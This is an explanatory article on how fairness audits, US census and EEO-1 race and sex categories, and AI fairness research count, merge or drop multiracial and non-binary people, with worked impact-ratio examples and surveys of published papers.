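# Multiracial and non-binary people in fairness measurement

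## What a group-fairness audit compares

A group-fairness audit tests whether an algorithm treats some groups worse than others. The auditor sorts people into groups, usually by race and by sex or gender, computes the same metric for each group, and compares the results. Researchers have audited face-analysis software and health-care algorithms this way, and New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have those tools audited.

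Two people might apply for a job through the same résumé-screening tool. One is Black and White, and the other is non-binary, meaning that their gender is not, or not only, man or woman. If the tool's published audit has rows only for Black applicants, White applicants, men and women, no row describes the first applicant as both Black and White, and no gender row describes the second at all. The tool scored both applicants, but a reader of the table cannot tell whether the auditor counted them, or in which rows.

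*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) describes group fairness as partitioning the population by a sensitive attribute (a variable such as race or sex) and requiring chosen statistics to be equal across the parts. This definition is part of the problem, because in mathematics a partition puts everyone in exactly one part. Someone who is Black and White belongs in both parts of a Black/White partition, and a non-binary person belongs in neither part of a man/woman partition.

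Group fairness is still the dominant approach in the field. It is easy to compute, and *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), a study of racial categories in computer vision, notes that it corresponds closely to legal ideas of fairness. The main alternative, individual fairness, requires only that similar people be treated similarly, so it doesn't need groups. But it does need a definition of what makes two people similar, and people rarely agree on one.

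### From the form to the published figure

The order of the steps in an audit matters, because a person lost at an early step rarely comes back at a later one.

An auditor first needs a race and a gender for each person. The simplest way to get them is to ask, using a form with a schema, a fixed list of categories that US employers often take from federal reporting forms. But these data are often missing. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) gives legal reasons (the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders from collecting such data) and reasons of trust, since people may not want to tell a large institution their race or gender. Auditors then use imputation, which fills in the missing value with a statistical guess, for instance a gender from a first name, or a race from a surname and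 ZIP code.

The auditor then cleans the data by removing duplicate and broken records, and often also records in which race or gender is blank or does not match the schema.

The auditor then assigns each remaining person to a group. This is simple for someone who ticked one race, but for someone who ticked two, the auditor needs a counting rule that specifies which group or groups the person counts in. Different rules can give different results from the same data. Once everyone is assigned, the auditor calculates a rate for each group and compares the rates.

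### Selection rates, the four-fifths rule and true positive rates

The simplest rate is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable result. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) built the city's hiring audits on it. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of 100 Hispanic women who apply for a job, of whom 40 get an interview: a selection rate of 40%. To compare groups, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The result is the impact ratio:

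impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

A ratio of 1.00 means a group is selected at the same rate as the most selected group. In the United States the usual warning line is 0.80, the "four-fifths rule", which comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under these guidelines, enforcement agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). This is a rule of thumb, because a smaller gap can still amount to adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

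The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), with a target of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for it to take effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal has since gone to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have followed by early December 2026. If the guidelines are rescinded, people could still sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind them, over a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more than others.

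The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the algorithm selects. Unlike the selection rate, it takes into account whether people are qualified. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, write it as TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number of qualified people selected and FN is the number of qualified people rejected. When this rate is equal across groups, researchers call it "equal opportunity".

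Suppose a tool screens 200 White and 100 Black applicants, with these results:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 200 | 100 |
| Selected | 100 | 42 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 42% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Qualified | 120 | 60 |
| Qualified and selected | 90 | 36 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 60% |

The impact ratio of 0.84 is above the four-fifths threshold, but the tool rejects 40% of the qualified Black applicants and 25% of the qualified White ones. An auditor who looked only at impact ratios would miss this sizeable gap. To calculate true positive rates, the auditor has to know who was qualified, including among those the tool rejected. New York City's rule requires selection rates or, for tools that give scores, the share of each group that scores above the median, but it does not require true positive rates.

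### Multiracial, non-binary, and two senses of "binary"

A multiracial person has, or identifies with, more than one of the races listed in a schema, while a monoracial person has only one. Who counts as either therefore depends on the schema. The 1978 guidelines count Pacific Islanders as Asian, while New York City's table gives them a separate row. An applicant with a Samoan parent and a Korean parent is therefore monoracial under the guidelines but multiracial under the city's table.

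Some schemas add a residual category, such as "Other", for everyone the named categories leave out. A stand-alone group has its own name and figures. The 1978 list has no multiracial entry, but New York City's sample table has a row for "Two or More Races", with 213 applicants and a selection rate of 45%. A non-Hispanic applicant who is Black and White would appear in that row, alongside people of every other mixture. The table's only sex rows are Male and Female.

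Machine-learning papers also use "non-binary" in a sense unrelated to gender. A binary variable has two values, so a "non-binary attribute" is often just a variable with three or more, such as race in a five-category list. Grazioso and colleagues' paper, subtitled "Not Everything is Binary", criticizes the practice of reducing many-valued traits and outcomes to two values. Dong and Wang, by contrast, use "nonbinary" to describe people. A method for "non-binary sensitive attributes" may therefore be of no use to a non-binary applicant. "Multi-valued attribute" is a clearer term for the statistical sense and leaves "non-binary" free for gender.

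A category can also be self-identified, meaning the person chooses it, or perceived, meaning others assign it. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, criticise fairness research for treating race as a fixed attribute, when it is socially constructed and has several dimensions. Dong and Wang draw on this line of work to choose the category by the purpose of the measurement, and they extend this test to gender. Perceived race matters for racial profiling, since an officer acts on what they see, while self-identified race is the right category for public health statistics.

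The choice between self-identified and perceived categories matters only when the two differ, as they sometimes do. *One Label, One Billion Faces* cites research in which observers often perceived Hispanic and Indigenous Americans less consistently than they did African and European Americans. An applicant who is both Black and White may tick both boxes and then meet an interviewer who sees a Black applicant. A non-binary applicant may meet an interviewer who sees a woman. Audits by self-identified and perceived category could therefore put the same person in different groups, and each could be the right audit for some form of discrimination.

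### Three ways to fall out of the table

Some audits have no category for non-binary people. In *End-To-End Bias Mitigation*, Feldman and Peake (2021) define the standard metrics as the selection rate for males minus the selection rate for females, and likewise for true positive rates. They acknowledge in a footnote that sex and gender are not strictly binary, but treat sex as two-valued for simplicity and because other fairness work does. They add that the same ideas extend to more categories, which is true, although a single subtraction cannot compare three or more groups.

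*Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025), a study of search and retrieval algorithms, defines gender as fluid and non-binary but analyses only two genders because the available information allowed no more. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, by Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), has a similar limit for multiracial people. Its method crosses race with gender and compares every subgroup with every other. The three researchers concede that the method makes no allowance for partial membership of a group, and they give the example of a person who identifies as multiracial.

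In other cases the auditor discards the record. New York City's sample audit excludes 250 people with an unknown sex or race/ethnicity category, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed, from every calculation. The city requires employers to publish the number of people excluded this way but not their selection rate, so readers can't tell how they fared. The number also combines people who skipped the question with people who found no answer that fit. Ghosh and colleagues describe a related practice in which practitioners drop whole minorities from their training data because the groups are too small for statistically significant results. They name Indigenous and trans people as examples of populations so small that discrimination against them is hard to trace.

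A person can also remain in the data under a label that does not fit. Automatic gender recognition, software that infers gender from visible features, routinely assigns such labels. In *Fairness through Feedback*, Quaresmini (2025) argues that gender cannot be inferred from such features and that the tools are often unreliable for non-binary and gender non-conforming people. If the software has only two gender categories, it classifies a non-binary applicant's photograph as showing a man or a woman, and the audit counts the applicant accordingly. People also choose labels that do not fit them when a form offers no other option.

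Small details of a form can determine which of these happens. When the form offers only "male" and "female", one non-binary applicant leaves the question blank and is counted among the 250 unknowns. Another picks the closer option and is counted as a woman. If the website requires an answer, the count of unknowns falls, but the audit is no more accurate.

### Harm that leaves no trace in the figures

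Suppose the tool in the earlier example, which screened 200 White and 100 Black applicants, also screened 20 applicants who are both Black and White, and selected 4 of them. Their selection rate would be 20% and their impact ratio 0.40, half the four-fifths threshold. If the auditor discards these 20 records, the published ratio for Black applicants stays at 0.84 and the tool passes, no matter how many of the 20 it selected.

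When an audit counts people under a label that does not fit them, the group's average can hide harm to them. New York City's sample table has 1,181 female applicants, of whom the tool selected 555, or 47.0%. Suppose 20 of these applicants were in fact non-binary and the tool rejected all of them. The selection rate among the remaining 1,161 women would be 47.8%, so rejecting every non-binary applicant would have lowered the reported rate by less than a percentage point. Carey and Wu make the general point that statistical fairness metrics offer guarantees to the "average" member of a group but none to the subgroups within it.

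Residual and catch-all rows can also hide differences between the groups they combine. Ghosh and colleagues found this in real data, using a model that predicts which law students will pass the bar exam. They computed its false negative rate, the share of passing students it had predicted would fail. The rate was 2.6% for "nonwhite" students overall, but 6.5% for Black men and 0.2% for Asian women, so the combined figure described neither group well.

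An audit that compares groups by one attribute at a time can miss unfairness to people in particular combinations of groups, a problem researchers call "fairness gerrymandering". In an illustration by Ghosh and colleagues, equal numbers of Black and White people pass a test, as do equal numbers of men and women, yet everyone who passes is a Black man or a White woman. An auditor can catch this by comparing combinations of race and gender, because the data include both for each person. But combining these columns can't identify a non-binary applicant who is recorded as female. For that, the auditor needs new data, collected with a form that lets applicants report their gender accurately.

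## How official forms turn people into categories

Few auditors draw up their own list of races, and in the United States most lists go back to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets standards for federal statistics, issued the directive in 1977 and revised it in 1997 and 2024. The census follows it, and so does the EEO-1, a yearly report in which larger private employers count their staff by race and sex for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). New York City took the race and sex categories for its hiring audits from the EEO-1. Whether an audit today has a separate category for multiracial applicants therefore depends partly on old arguments about the census.

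### From the one-drop rule to "mark one or more"

From 1790 until the mid-twentieth century, census enumerators visited each household and decided people's race largely by looking at them. KFF's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data* (2024), a health-policy brief, describes how the nineteenth-century census added the categories "mulatto", "quadroon" and "octoroon" for supposed shares of Black ancestry. The 1930 census dropped these mixed categories, and enumerators then followed rules that assigned each mixed person to a single group. Someone with White and other ancestry counted as non-White, and someone with two non-White ancestries took the father's race. Someone who was Black and White counted as Black under the "one-drop rule", which held that any trace of African ancestry made a person Black. That idea was much older, and under slavery it had ensured that the children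 of White enslavers and enslaved Black people stayed enslaved.

Self-identification came with the mail-in census, which the Census Bureau fully adopted in 1970. But the first version of Directive 15, issued in 1977, still allowed only one race per person. It listed four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and, separately, Hispanic origin or its absence. For people of mixed race, agencies were to use "the category which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). This is a perceived category, since it depends on how the community sees the person. OMB wanted the list for civil-rights compliance, grant reporting and statistics, and warned in the preamble against treating it as scientific or anthropological.

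By the 1990s some parents who did not want to choose one race for their children wanted a box marked "multiracial". Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, describe a movement of only a few thousand people, led mostly by White women married to Black men. Newt Gingrich and other Republicans in Congress supported the movement. Civil-rights organisations, including the NAACP, the National Urban League and the National Council of La Raza, opposed the box because they feared it would reduce the number of people counted in single-race categories and weaken the enforcement of civil-rights law.

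The fear had a basis in arithmetic. Suppose 10% of a city's workers count as Black, but only 8% of one employer's staff do. If a fifth of the city's Black workers chose a multiracial box on the census instead, while the employer kept classifying its staff by sight, the city's figure would fall to 8% and the employer's shortfall would disappear even if it had hired no one.

In its 1997 revision, OMB compromised by letting people mark one or more races instead of adding a multiracial box. The census adopted this in 2000. Anyone who marked Black and White was recorded as both, and the government could still count that person with the minority group for legal purposes. The 1997 revision also separated Pacific Islanders from Asians.

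At first the change made little difference, because only about 2% of people marked more than one race in 2000. Kenneth Prewitt, who had directed the Census Bureau in 2000, wrote in 2005 that "mark one or more" would not disrupt anything until the multiple-race population reached about 10%. But with five official races plus "some other race", the form allows 57 combinations of two or more. Axios' *America's hidden race data* cites a UCLA report that casts doubt on whether people in these 57 combinations share one mixed-race experience, giving the example of a person who is White and Black and another who is Japanese and Mexican.

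### How the census, the 2024 standard and the EEO-1 record several races

The 2020 census had separate questions on Hispanic origin and race. The government treated Hispanic origin as an ethnicity that people of any race could have, and people could tick as many race boxes as they liked. OMB's 2024 standard merges the two questions into one, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and allows several answers. It has seven categories. Five are the races of the 1997 standard (Asian, White, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Black, and American Indian or Alaska Native), and the other two are Hispanic or Latino and Middle Eastern or North African.

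The EEO-1 also has seven rows, but the categories differ, and each employee goes in exactly one. Anyone Hispanic goes in the Hispanic row, whatever their race. Everyone else goes in one of five single-race rows or in "Two or More Races", which the EEOC added in 2007. Employers should ask staff to identify themselves, but if someone declines, the employer may use personnel records or observation instead. The "Two or More Races" count is therefore partly self-identified and partly perceived, and the published totals do not separate the two.

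The same people come out differently in each schema:

| Person | 2020 census | 2024 standard | EEO-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black and White | Black and White | Black and White | Two or More Races |
| Black and Hispanic | Hispanic by ethnicity, Black by race | Black and Hispanic | Hispanic or Latino |
| Lebanese | White | Middle Eastern or North African | White |
| Lebanese and Irish | White | Middle Eastern or North African, and White | White |

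A person with Lebanese and Irish parents has one race under the older schemas and two categories under the new one. Only the EEO-1 leaves a person who is Black and Hispanic out of its Black figures.

The EEO-1's one-row rule undercounts some groups far more than others. In an analysis of 2023 survey data, KFF found that 81% of American Indian and Alaska Native people and 66% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people identified with more than one racial or ethnic group. The share was about a fifth for Asian, Black and White people. If an employer's workforce had the same mix, only about one in five of its American Indian and Alaska Native staff would be counted in the EEO-1 row for that group. The rest would be counted under "Two or More Races" or "Hispanic or Latino".

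OMB merged the questions mainly because many Latinos found no box that fitted them on the old race question and chose "some other race". In a 2015 Census Bureau test, a combined question cut the share of people giving that answer, alone or with another, from 10.2% to 1.5%. But about 70% of Hispanic respondents ticked Hispanic and nothing else, and only 1.3% were counted as Black alone. Some researchers worry that a combined question will make the statistics on Afro-Latinos less detailed, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026).

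It also makes "two or more" ambiguous. Someone who ticks Hispanic and White has given two answers, but under the older rules that person has one race and one ethnicity. Starr and Pao show that in the 2015 test, 30% of Hispanic respondents would count as "two or more" if any two boxes qualified, but only 5.5% would if both boxes had to be races in the older sense. The 2024 standard requires agencies to publish as much detail as possible on people who give several answers, but lets them choose how to tabulate those answers. An agency can count people in every category they ticked, list the most common combinations, or put everyone with several answers in one group.

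### How the 2020 census reclassified people who ticked one race

In 2010 the census counted 9 million multiracial people, or 2.9% of the population. In 2020 it counted 33.8 million, or 10.2%, which was Prewitt's threshold. Newspapers reported a multiracial boom, although the Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey had put the share at 3.4% in 2019.

Much of the jump came from a change in method. For the first time, the 2020 form had a line on which people who ticked White or Black could write their origins. The Bureau then processed the answers in several steps:

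1. It recorded the race or races that the person had ticked.
2. It gave a code to each written-in origin, up to six per person.
3. An algorithm looked up which race each origin belonged to.
4. If an origin belonged to a race that the person had not ticked, the algorithm added that race.

The Bureau counted some people as two races because of what they wrote in, even though they had ticked only one. Someone who ticked White and wrote "Argentina" was counted as White and "some other race", because the Bureau's list placed no Latin American country under any of the named races. Someone who ticked Black and wrote "Dominican Republic" was counted as Black and "some other race". A White immigrant who wrote "South African" was counted as White and Black, and someone who ticked White and wrote "English, German, Cherokee" was counted as White and American Indian.

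The Bureau has not published a count of the people it reclassified, so Starr and Pao had to estimate the effect indirectly. They compared the 2019 American Community Survey with the 2021 survey, which used the Bureau's new method. Two years is too short for the population itself to change much. Among Hispanic respondents, the number recorded as White alone fell by about two thirds, while the number recorded as White and "some other race" rose roughly eightfold. Among people with Kenyan, South African or Zimbabwean ancestry, the number recorded as White alone fell sharply and the number recorded as Black and White rose sharply, although the absolute numbers were small.

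The age pattern also makes it unlikely that more mixed births or changing identities caused the rise. The multiracial count rose by almost 700% among people aged 65 and over, and by less among the young. Either cause should have produced the steepest rise among the young, as happened between 2000 and 2010.

The census totals fit this account. The number of Hispanic people classified as multiracial rose from 3.0 million to 20.3 million, an increase that made up about 70% of the national growth in the multiracial population.

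Starr and Pao conclude that the boom was "largely a statistical illusion", and good evidence supports this. That evidence can't give an exact figure, because the new write-in line and the algorithm were introduced together and comparing two years can't separate their effects. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the Bureau also attributes a substantial share of the increase to better question design, coding and processing, and the rest to demographic change.

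The Bureau and its critics disagree about whether the new method was an improvement. The Bureau argues that people wrote these details in answer to a question about race, so ignoring them would discard part of the answer. This argument is fairly persuasive for the person who wrote "Cherokee" but much weaker for the person who wrote "Argentina", a country with many White people. Starr and Pao object in both cases because people often know of ancestors who play no part in how they see themselves. They want the Bureau to stop correcting people who report one race.

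The recoding can mislead an auditor who compares a firm's applicants with census figures. Suppose 4% of the applicants tick two or more races. The firm seems to attract fewer than half the multiracial applicants it should when compared with the 2020 census, but looks normal when compared with the 2019 survey. The 2019 survey is the fairer comparison because it and the firm both classified people by the boxes they ticked. The recoding also affects civil-rights enforcement. A person who ticked only White can become multiracial because of an origin they wrote in, and then count with a minority group under the federal rule for multiracial answers.

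### Where the 2024 standard stands in December 2026

The 2024 standard is still official policy, but agencies do not yet have to use it, and the administration is reconsidering it. In September 2025, OMB (2025) confirmed that the standard's provisions "continue to be in effect" but gave agencies six more months, until September 28, 2029, to bring their forms into line. It also postponed the deadline for agencies' plans for doing so, which OMB (2026) has since moved again, to March 28, 2027.

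In December 2025, US chief statistician Mark Calabria said the delay was meant to give agencies more time "while we review". This was the first public confirmation that officials might abandon the new categories (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025).

Some agencies have already changed their surveys, but the Census Bureau has dropped its plan to use the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey. It was still pointing reporters to that plan in April 2026. In a notice dated May 11, it said it would keep the 1997 standard, as Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reported.

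The EEOC must submit a race and ethnicity action plan to OMB by March 2027. The law firm NT Lakis notes in *OMB Delays Agencies' Race and Ethnicity Action Plans to March 2027* that agencies will settle many details only when they revise their forms. Until the EEOC revises the EEO-1, a Lebanese employee is still classified as White on that form, and audits that copy its categories will have none for Middle Eastern applicants.

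A larger change may come first, because in September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. The proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), argues that a count for dividing seats in Congress "should be colorblind" and calls race an immaterial characteristic. The Bureau also expects a shorter form to get more replies. It could still ask about race on other surveys, including the American Community Survey, and take race data from government records.

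Civil-rights advocates object that relying on records would let the government decide people's race instead of letting them report it themselves. Multiracial people have particular reason to worry, because an old record may list only one of their races, or a race that a clerk chose. The Bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed racial counts without asking people, or whether records would replace their answers.

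The public submitted 149,928 comments before the November 2 deadline, according to a count by Hands Off Our Census (2026), a coalition critical of the plan. The Bureau must send Congress its topics for the 2030 census by April 1, 2027, and Congress makes the final decision.

### Sex and gender on official forms

The US census has let people select more than one race since 2000, but official forms usually still ask about gender in one question with two answers. The 2020 census offered only "male" and "female" for each member of a household. A non-binary person who left the question blank was still counted as one or the other, because the Census Bureau fills in missing answers by imputation.

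A simple remedy is to add a third option, as Australia did in its 2021 census. People could choose "male", "female" or "non-binary sex", and 43,220 chose the last. The Australian Bureau of Statistics warned that this number did not measure how many Australians are non-binary, because people had understood the term in different ways. The wording confused sex, which concerns the body, with gender, which concerns identity. For its standard tables, the bureau assigned these people to male or female at random with an even chance of each, so anyone who had chosen the third option to avoid being called a man or a woman was still counted as one.

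Asking two separate questions avoids that confusion. In 2022 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended asking first about sex assigned at birth and then about current gender. These questions can identify a transgender woman who answers "male" to the first and "female" to the second, whereas a single question about gender records her only as a woman. Non-binary people have to choose "I use a different term" and write theirs in, because the recommended gender question doesn't list "non-binary" as an answer. The question about sex at birth also asks transgender people for information they may not want an employer to have.

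Some US agencies had begun to use such questions. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, a frequent online survey that started during the pandemic, began asking about both sex at birth and current gender in 2021. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which defines sex as either male or female, fixed from conception. It requires any federal form that asks for a person's sex to list only those two answers and bars all federal forms from asking about gender identity. Agencies then removed gender-identity questions from their surveys.

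The order also affected identity documents and employment data. The State Department, which had offered an "X" on passports since 2022, stopped issuing it within days of the order. In November 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the government to enforce the new passport policy while a lawsuit against it continued.

Employers could once report non-binary staff in a comments box on the EEO-1, outside the main table, but the EEOC removed that option from the collection it opened in May 2025. The Census Bureau's proposal of September 2026 goes a little further. Michigan Public reports that it would bar the census from asking about sexual orientation, a question the census has never directly asked.

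The order binds federal agencies, not private employers or cities. A company can still offer "non-binary" on its own application form, and an auditor can still use the answer. But if a company builds its records around the EEO-1, its auditor will find only "male" and "female" in the data.

A better form let Canada count its non-binary people, but most of its detailed tables still do not report on them separately. The 2021 census asked for sex at birth and then for gender, with "male", "female" and a space to write in another answer. Statistics Canada, the national statistical office, could then report that 41,355 people aged 15 and over were non-binary, about 0.14% of that population. Few countries had ever had such a figure. Because detailed data on so small a group could expose individuals, the agency uses two categories in most of these tables, "Men+" and "Women+", and distributes non-binary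 people between them. The plus sign indicates that a category includes some non-binary people, but readers cannot work out how those people fared.

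## Which categories fairness researchers use, and whom they drop

Academic researchers, who devise fairness metrics and test ways to reduce bias, can choose their own demographic categories, and most have chosen two races and two genders. Employers who commission hiring audits usually take their categories from a government form instead. The researchers' choices still affect audits, because auditors rely on the metrics and software that this research produces.

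### Race in fairness papers from 2018 to 2020

Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, studied the early years of FAccT, a leading academic conference on algorithmic fairness. They read 60 papers from 2018 to 2020 that dealt with fairness or bias and mentioned race. In 24 of these, race was only an example or a concept. Another 12 defined racial groups in the abstract and left it to whoever used the method to say which groups they were. The remaining 24 named specific categories, as follows:

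| Type of schema | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Black/White | 11 |
| White/non-White | 3 |
| Black/non-Black | 2 |
| More than two races | 8 |
| Skin tone | 2 |

The counts add up to more than 24 because some papers used several schemas. The 24 papers used 14 different schemas. The eight papers that listed more than two races used nine different lists between them. All nine lists included Black and White, seven included Hispanic, and five included Asian. No paper used the exact list from the US census.

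One paper reported its results under three sets of categories. The longest had seven categories, including Asian, Hispanic, "Mixed" and "Other". The next had no Asian or Hispanic category, and the paper did not explain whether it counted those people as "Other" or excluded them from the analysis. The shortest had only Black and White.

Only three of the 24 papers disclosed how they classified multiracial people. One had a "mixed" category, one put them in "other", and one excluded them. In most of the others, readers can't tell whether someone who is Black and White was left out, counted as Black, or counted in both groups. A researcher could defend any of these choices, and Abdu and colleagues warn that one could hide discrimination by choosing whichever categories make the results look equal.

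A paper that doesn't explain its choice of categories didn't necessarily drop anyone. Its researchers may have explained the choice in supplementary material, which the survey did not cover, or they may have had no choice because their data already listed only one race for each person.

### How researchers reduced COMPAS to two groups

COMPAS is a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica investigated it for racial bias and released the data, which cover people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The dataset became one of the most popular in fairness research. It puts each defendant in one of six racial categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American or Other.

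Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 142 fairness publications from 2021 or earlier, of which 69 used COMPAS. For 59 of these, they could work out from the text or the code what the researchers had done with race:

| Treatment of the six categories | Publications |
| --- | --- |
| Discarded some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |
| Kept all six | 1 |

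Of the 59 publications, 53 ended up with only two groups. The most common method was to keep the African-American and Caucasian defendants and delete everyone else. Apart from the one publication that kept all the data, none had a separate group for Asian or Native American defendants.

Either treatment can hide the tool's mistakes about Hispanic defendants. Deleting their records removes those mistakes from the results, and sorting everyone into "African-American" and "Other" averages those mistakes with the results for White defendants.

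COMPAS has no category for multiracial defendants, so researchers cannot identify them in the data. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, tried to determine how they were classified and could not. They may be in "Other", or someone may have picked one of their races, and there is no record of whether defendants chose their own category. A defendant who is Black and White might therefore be in the African-American group of nearly every COMPAS study, or might have been deleted from most of them along with "Other". Even the publication that kept all six categories could not have reported on multiracial defendants.

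Choices like these can change which algorithm looks fairest. Simson and colleagues showed this with data on a Portuguese bank's telemarketing calls, which researchers had prepared in seven different ways across nine publications. Some researchers had looked for unfairness by age, others by job or marital status, and their age cutoffs differed. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each version, then ranked the models by accuracy and by fairness.

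The accuracy rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. For fairness the average was 0.04, so a model's rank in one version barely predicted its rank in another. Because the versions differed in several ways at once, the experiment can't show how much of the change in fairness rankings came from merging groups. But it does show that "the fairest model on this dataset" means little unless a paper also reports how the groups were formed.

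### Surveys of gender in AI research

Surveys of research in several fields, starting with automatic gender recognition, have found that papers often treat gender as binary. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) argued that treating gender as binary, fixed and visible in the body erases transgender people from research. According to Vice, Keyes studied 58 papers from 30 years of facial recognition research and found that more than 90% treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable.

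Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, reviewed papers on gender bias in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. They read 126 papers gathered in 2020, and later a random sample of 50 from 2020 and 2021. About half of the papers never explained what they meant by gender, so the researchers inferred it from the methods. For example, a paper that compares how a model completes sentences about "he" and "she" treats gender as binary, even if it never states this. Of the first 126 papers, 118 considered only men and women, and seven gave too little information to tell.

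*Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) found 73 papers from 2017 to 2021 that used gender as a variable in research on search engines and recommender systems. Eleven of these went beyond a two-way split in some way, but none had a category for non-binary people. Some added a category such as "unisex", which describes products anyone can use, not a person's gender. Others acknowledged that gender is not binary but used two categories anyway.

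Pinney and colleagues also found that 53 of the 73 papers used self-reported gender, which researchers usually regard as the most respectful source. Self-reporting didn't help non-binary people here, because many of the systems that collect it offer only two options.

Two later surveys each cover ten years of research. *Beyond the binary* (2024) reviewed 107 papers on speech technology. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems from major AI and fairness venues, 151 of which studied gender.

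| Survey | Field and period | Papers on gender | Binary only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyes | Gender recognition, 30 years to 2018 | 58 | Over 90% |
| Devinney and colleagues, first batch | NLP, gathered in 2020 | 126 | 94% |
| Devinney and colleagues, second batch | NLP, 2020–21 | 50 | 82% |
| Pinney and colleagues | Search and recommendation, 2017–21 | 73 | 85% |
| *Beyond the binary* | Speech technology, ten years | 107 | 86% |
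| Ghosh and Wilson | Bias in AI, ten years to January 2025 | 151 | 91% |

The surveys defined "binary" in slightly different ways, so small differences between the rows mean little. The drop from 94% to 82% in NLP is larger, and Devinney and colleagues see it as a slight improvement. But they found the two batches of papers by different methods, which may account for part of the drop. One paper in the first batch included non-binary genders in its methods, compared with four in the second.

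### Has practice changed?

Researchers now often acknowledge that they have left non-binary people out. Of the 138 papers in Ghosh and Wilson's survey that included only two genders, 114 mentioned this as a limitation. In Pinney and colleagues' older sample, only a handful did. The two surveys cover different fields, so their results aren't directly comparable, but Devinney and colleagues also saw such statements become more common between their two batches of papers.

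The counting itself has changed less. *Beyond the binary* found that papers with a broader definition of gender began to increase in 2023, but papers with a binary one were still the majority that year. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 still use two genders:

- *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* analysed only men and women, for lack of other data.
- *Towards Fair Rankings* (2025) asked people to label documents as male, female or neutral. Its instructions define a neutral document as one that mentions no specific gender or that covers "both genders (male and female) equally". A biography of a non-binary person fits none of the three labels.
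- *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of peer review at a conference, guessed authors' genders from their names. It concedes that this makes gender "a binary many authors do not occupy".

In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) measured whether AI systems that look up documents before answering a question favoured men or women on topics such as human rights or film. They write in their ethics statement that non-binary and transgender people are "absent from every number we report". They say this is because a rate for each topic needs enough cases in each group, and their datasets had enough for only two labels.

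One of those datasets came from TREC Fair Ranking, a shared test for search systems. Pinney and colleagues had cited it as a rare example of data that includes non-binary identities where they are known. So the obstacle was probably too few non-binary people for this analysis, rather than the lack of a way to record them.

More data would not have been enough, however, because the metric that Park and colleagues use is also limited to two groups. It is the share of questions on which the system picks the man minus the share on which it picks the woman. They acknowledge that an attribute with more values would require comparing two groups at a time, which they have not tested. Pinney and colleagues advise against such methods even when only binary data are available, since the analysis then can't be extended when better data arrive. One of them, Michael Ekstrand, had acknowledged non-binary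 authors in an earlier study of book authors' gender but used a statistical method that could not include them.

Some recent work includes non-binary people. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tests how language models handle non-binary pronouns as well as "he" and "she". This kind of test is easier to broaden than a hiring audit, because researchers can write as many test sentences as they need, whereas a hiring audit needs real applicants who have said they are non-binary.

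There is less evidence on recent practice for race. Simson and colleagues checked a set of papers from 2023 and found that data practices had largely stayed the same. The main change was that researchers had quickly adopted Folktables, a collection of datasets built from US census surveys, with much more detailed racial categories than COMPAS. But researchers may not use all of these categories, just as COMPAS studies have used only two of the six available.

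### Why researchers end up with two groups

Most researchers don't say why they chose their categories. Only nine of the 24 FAccT papers with specific racial categories gave any reason. The explanations below therefore rest on what a minority of authors wrote and on what the surveyors inferred. Simson and colleagues call part of their explanation speculation.

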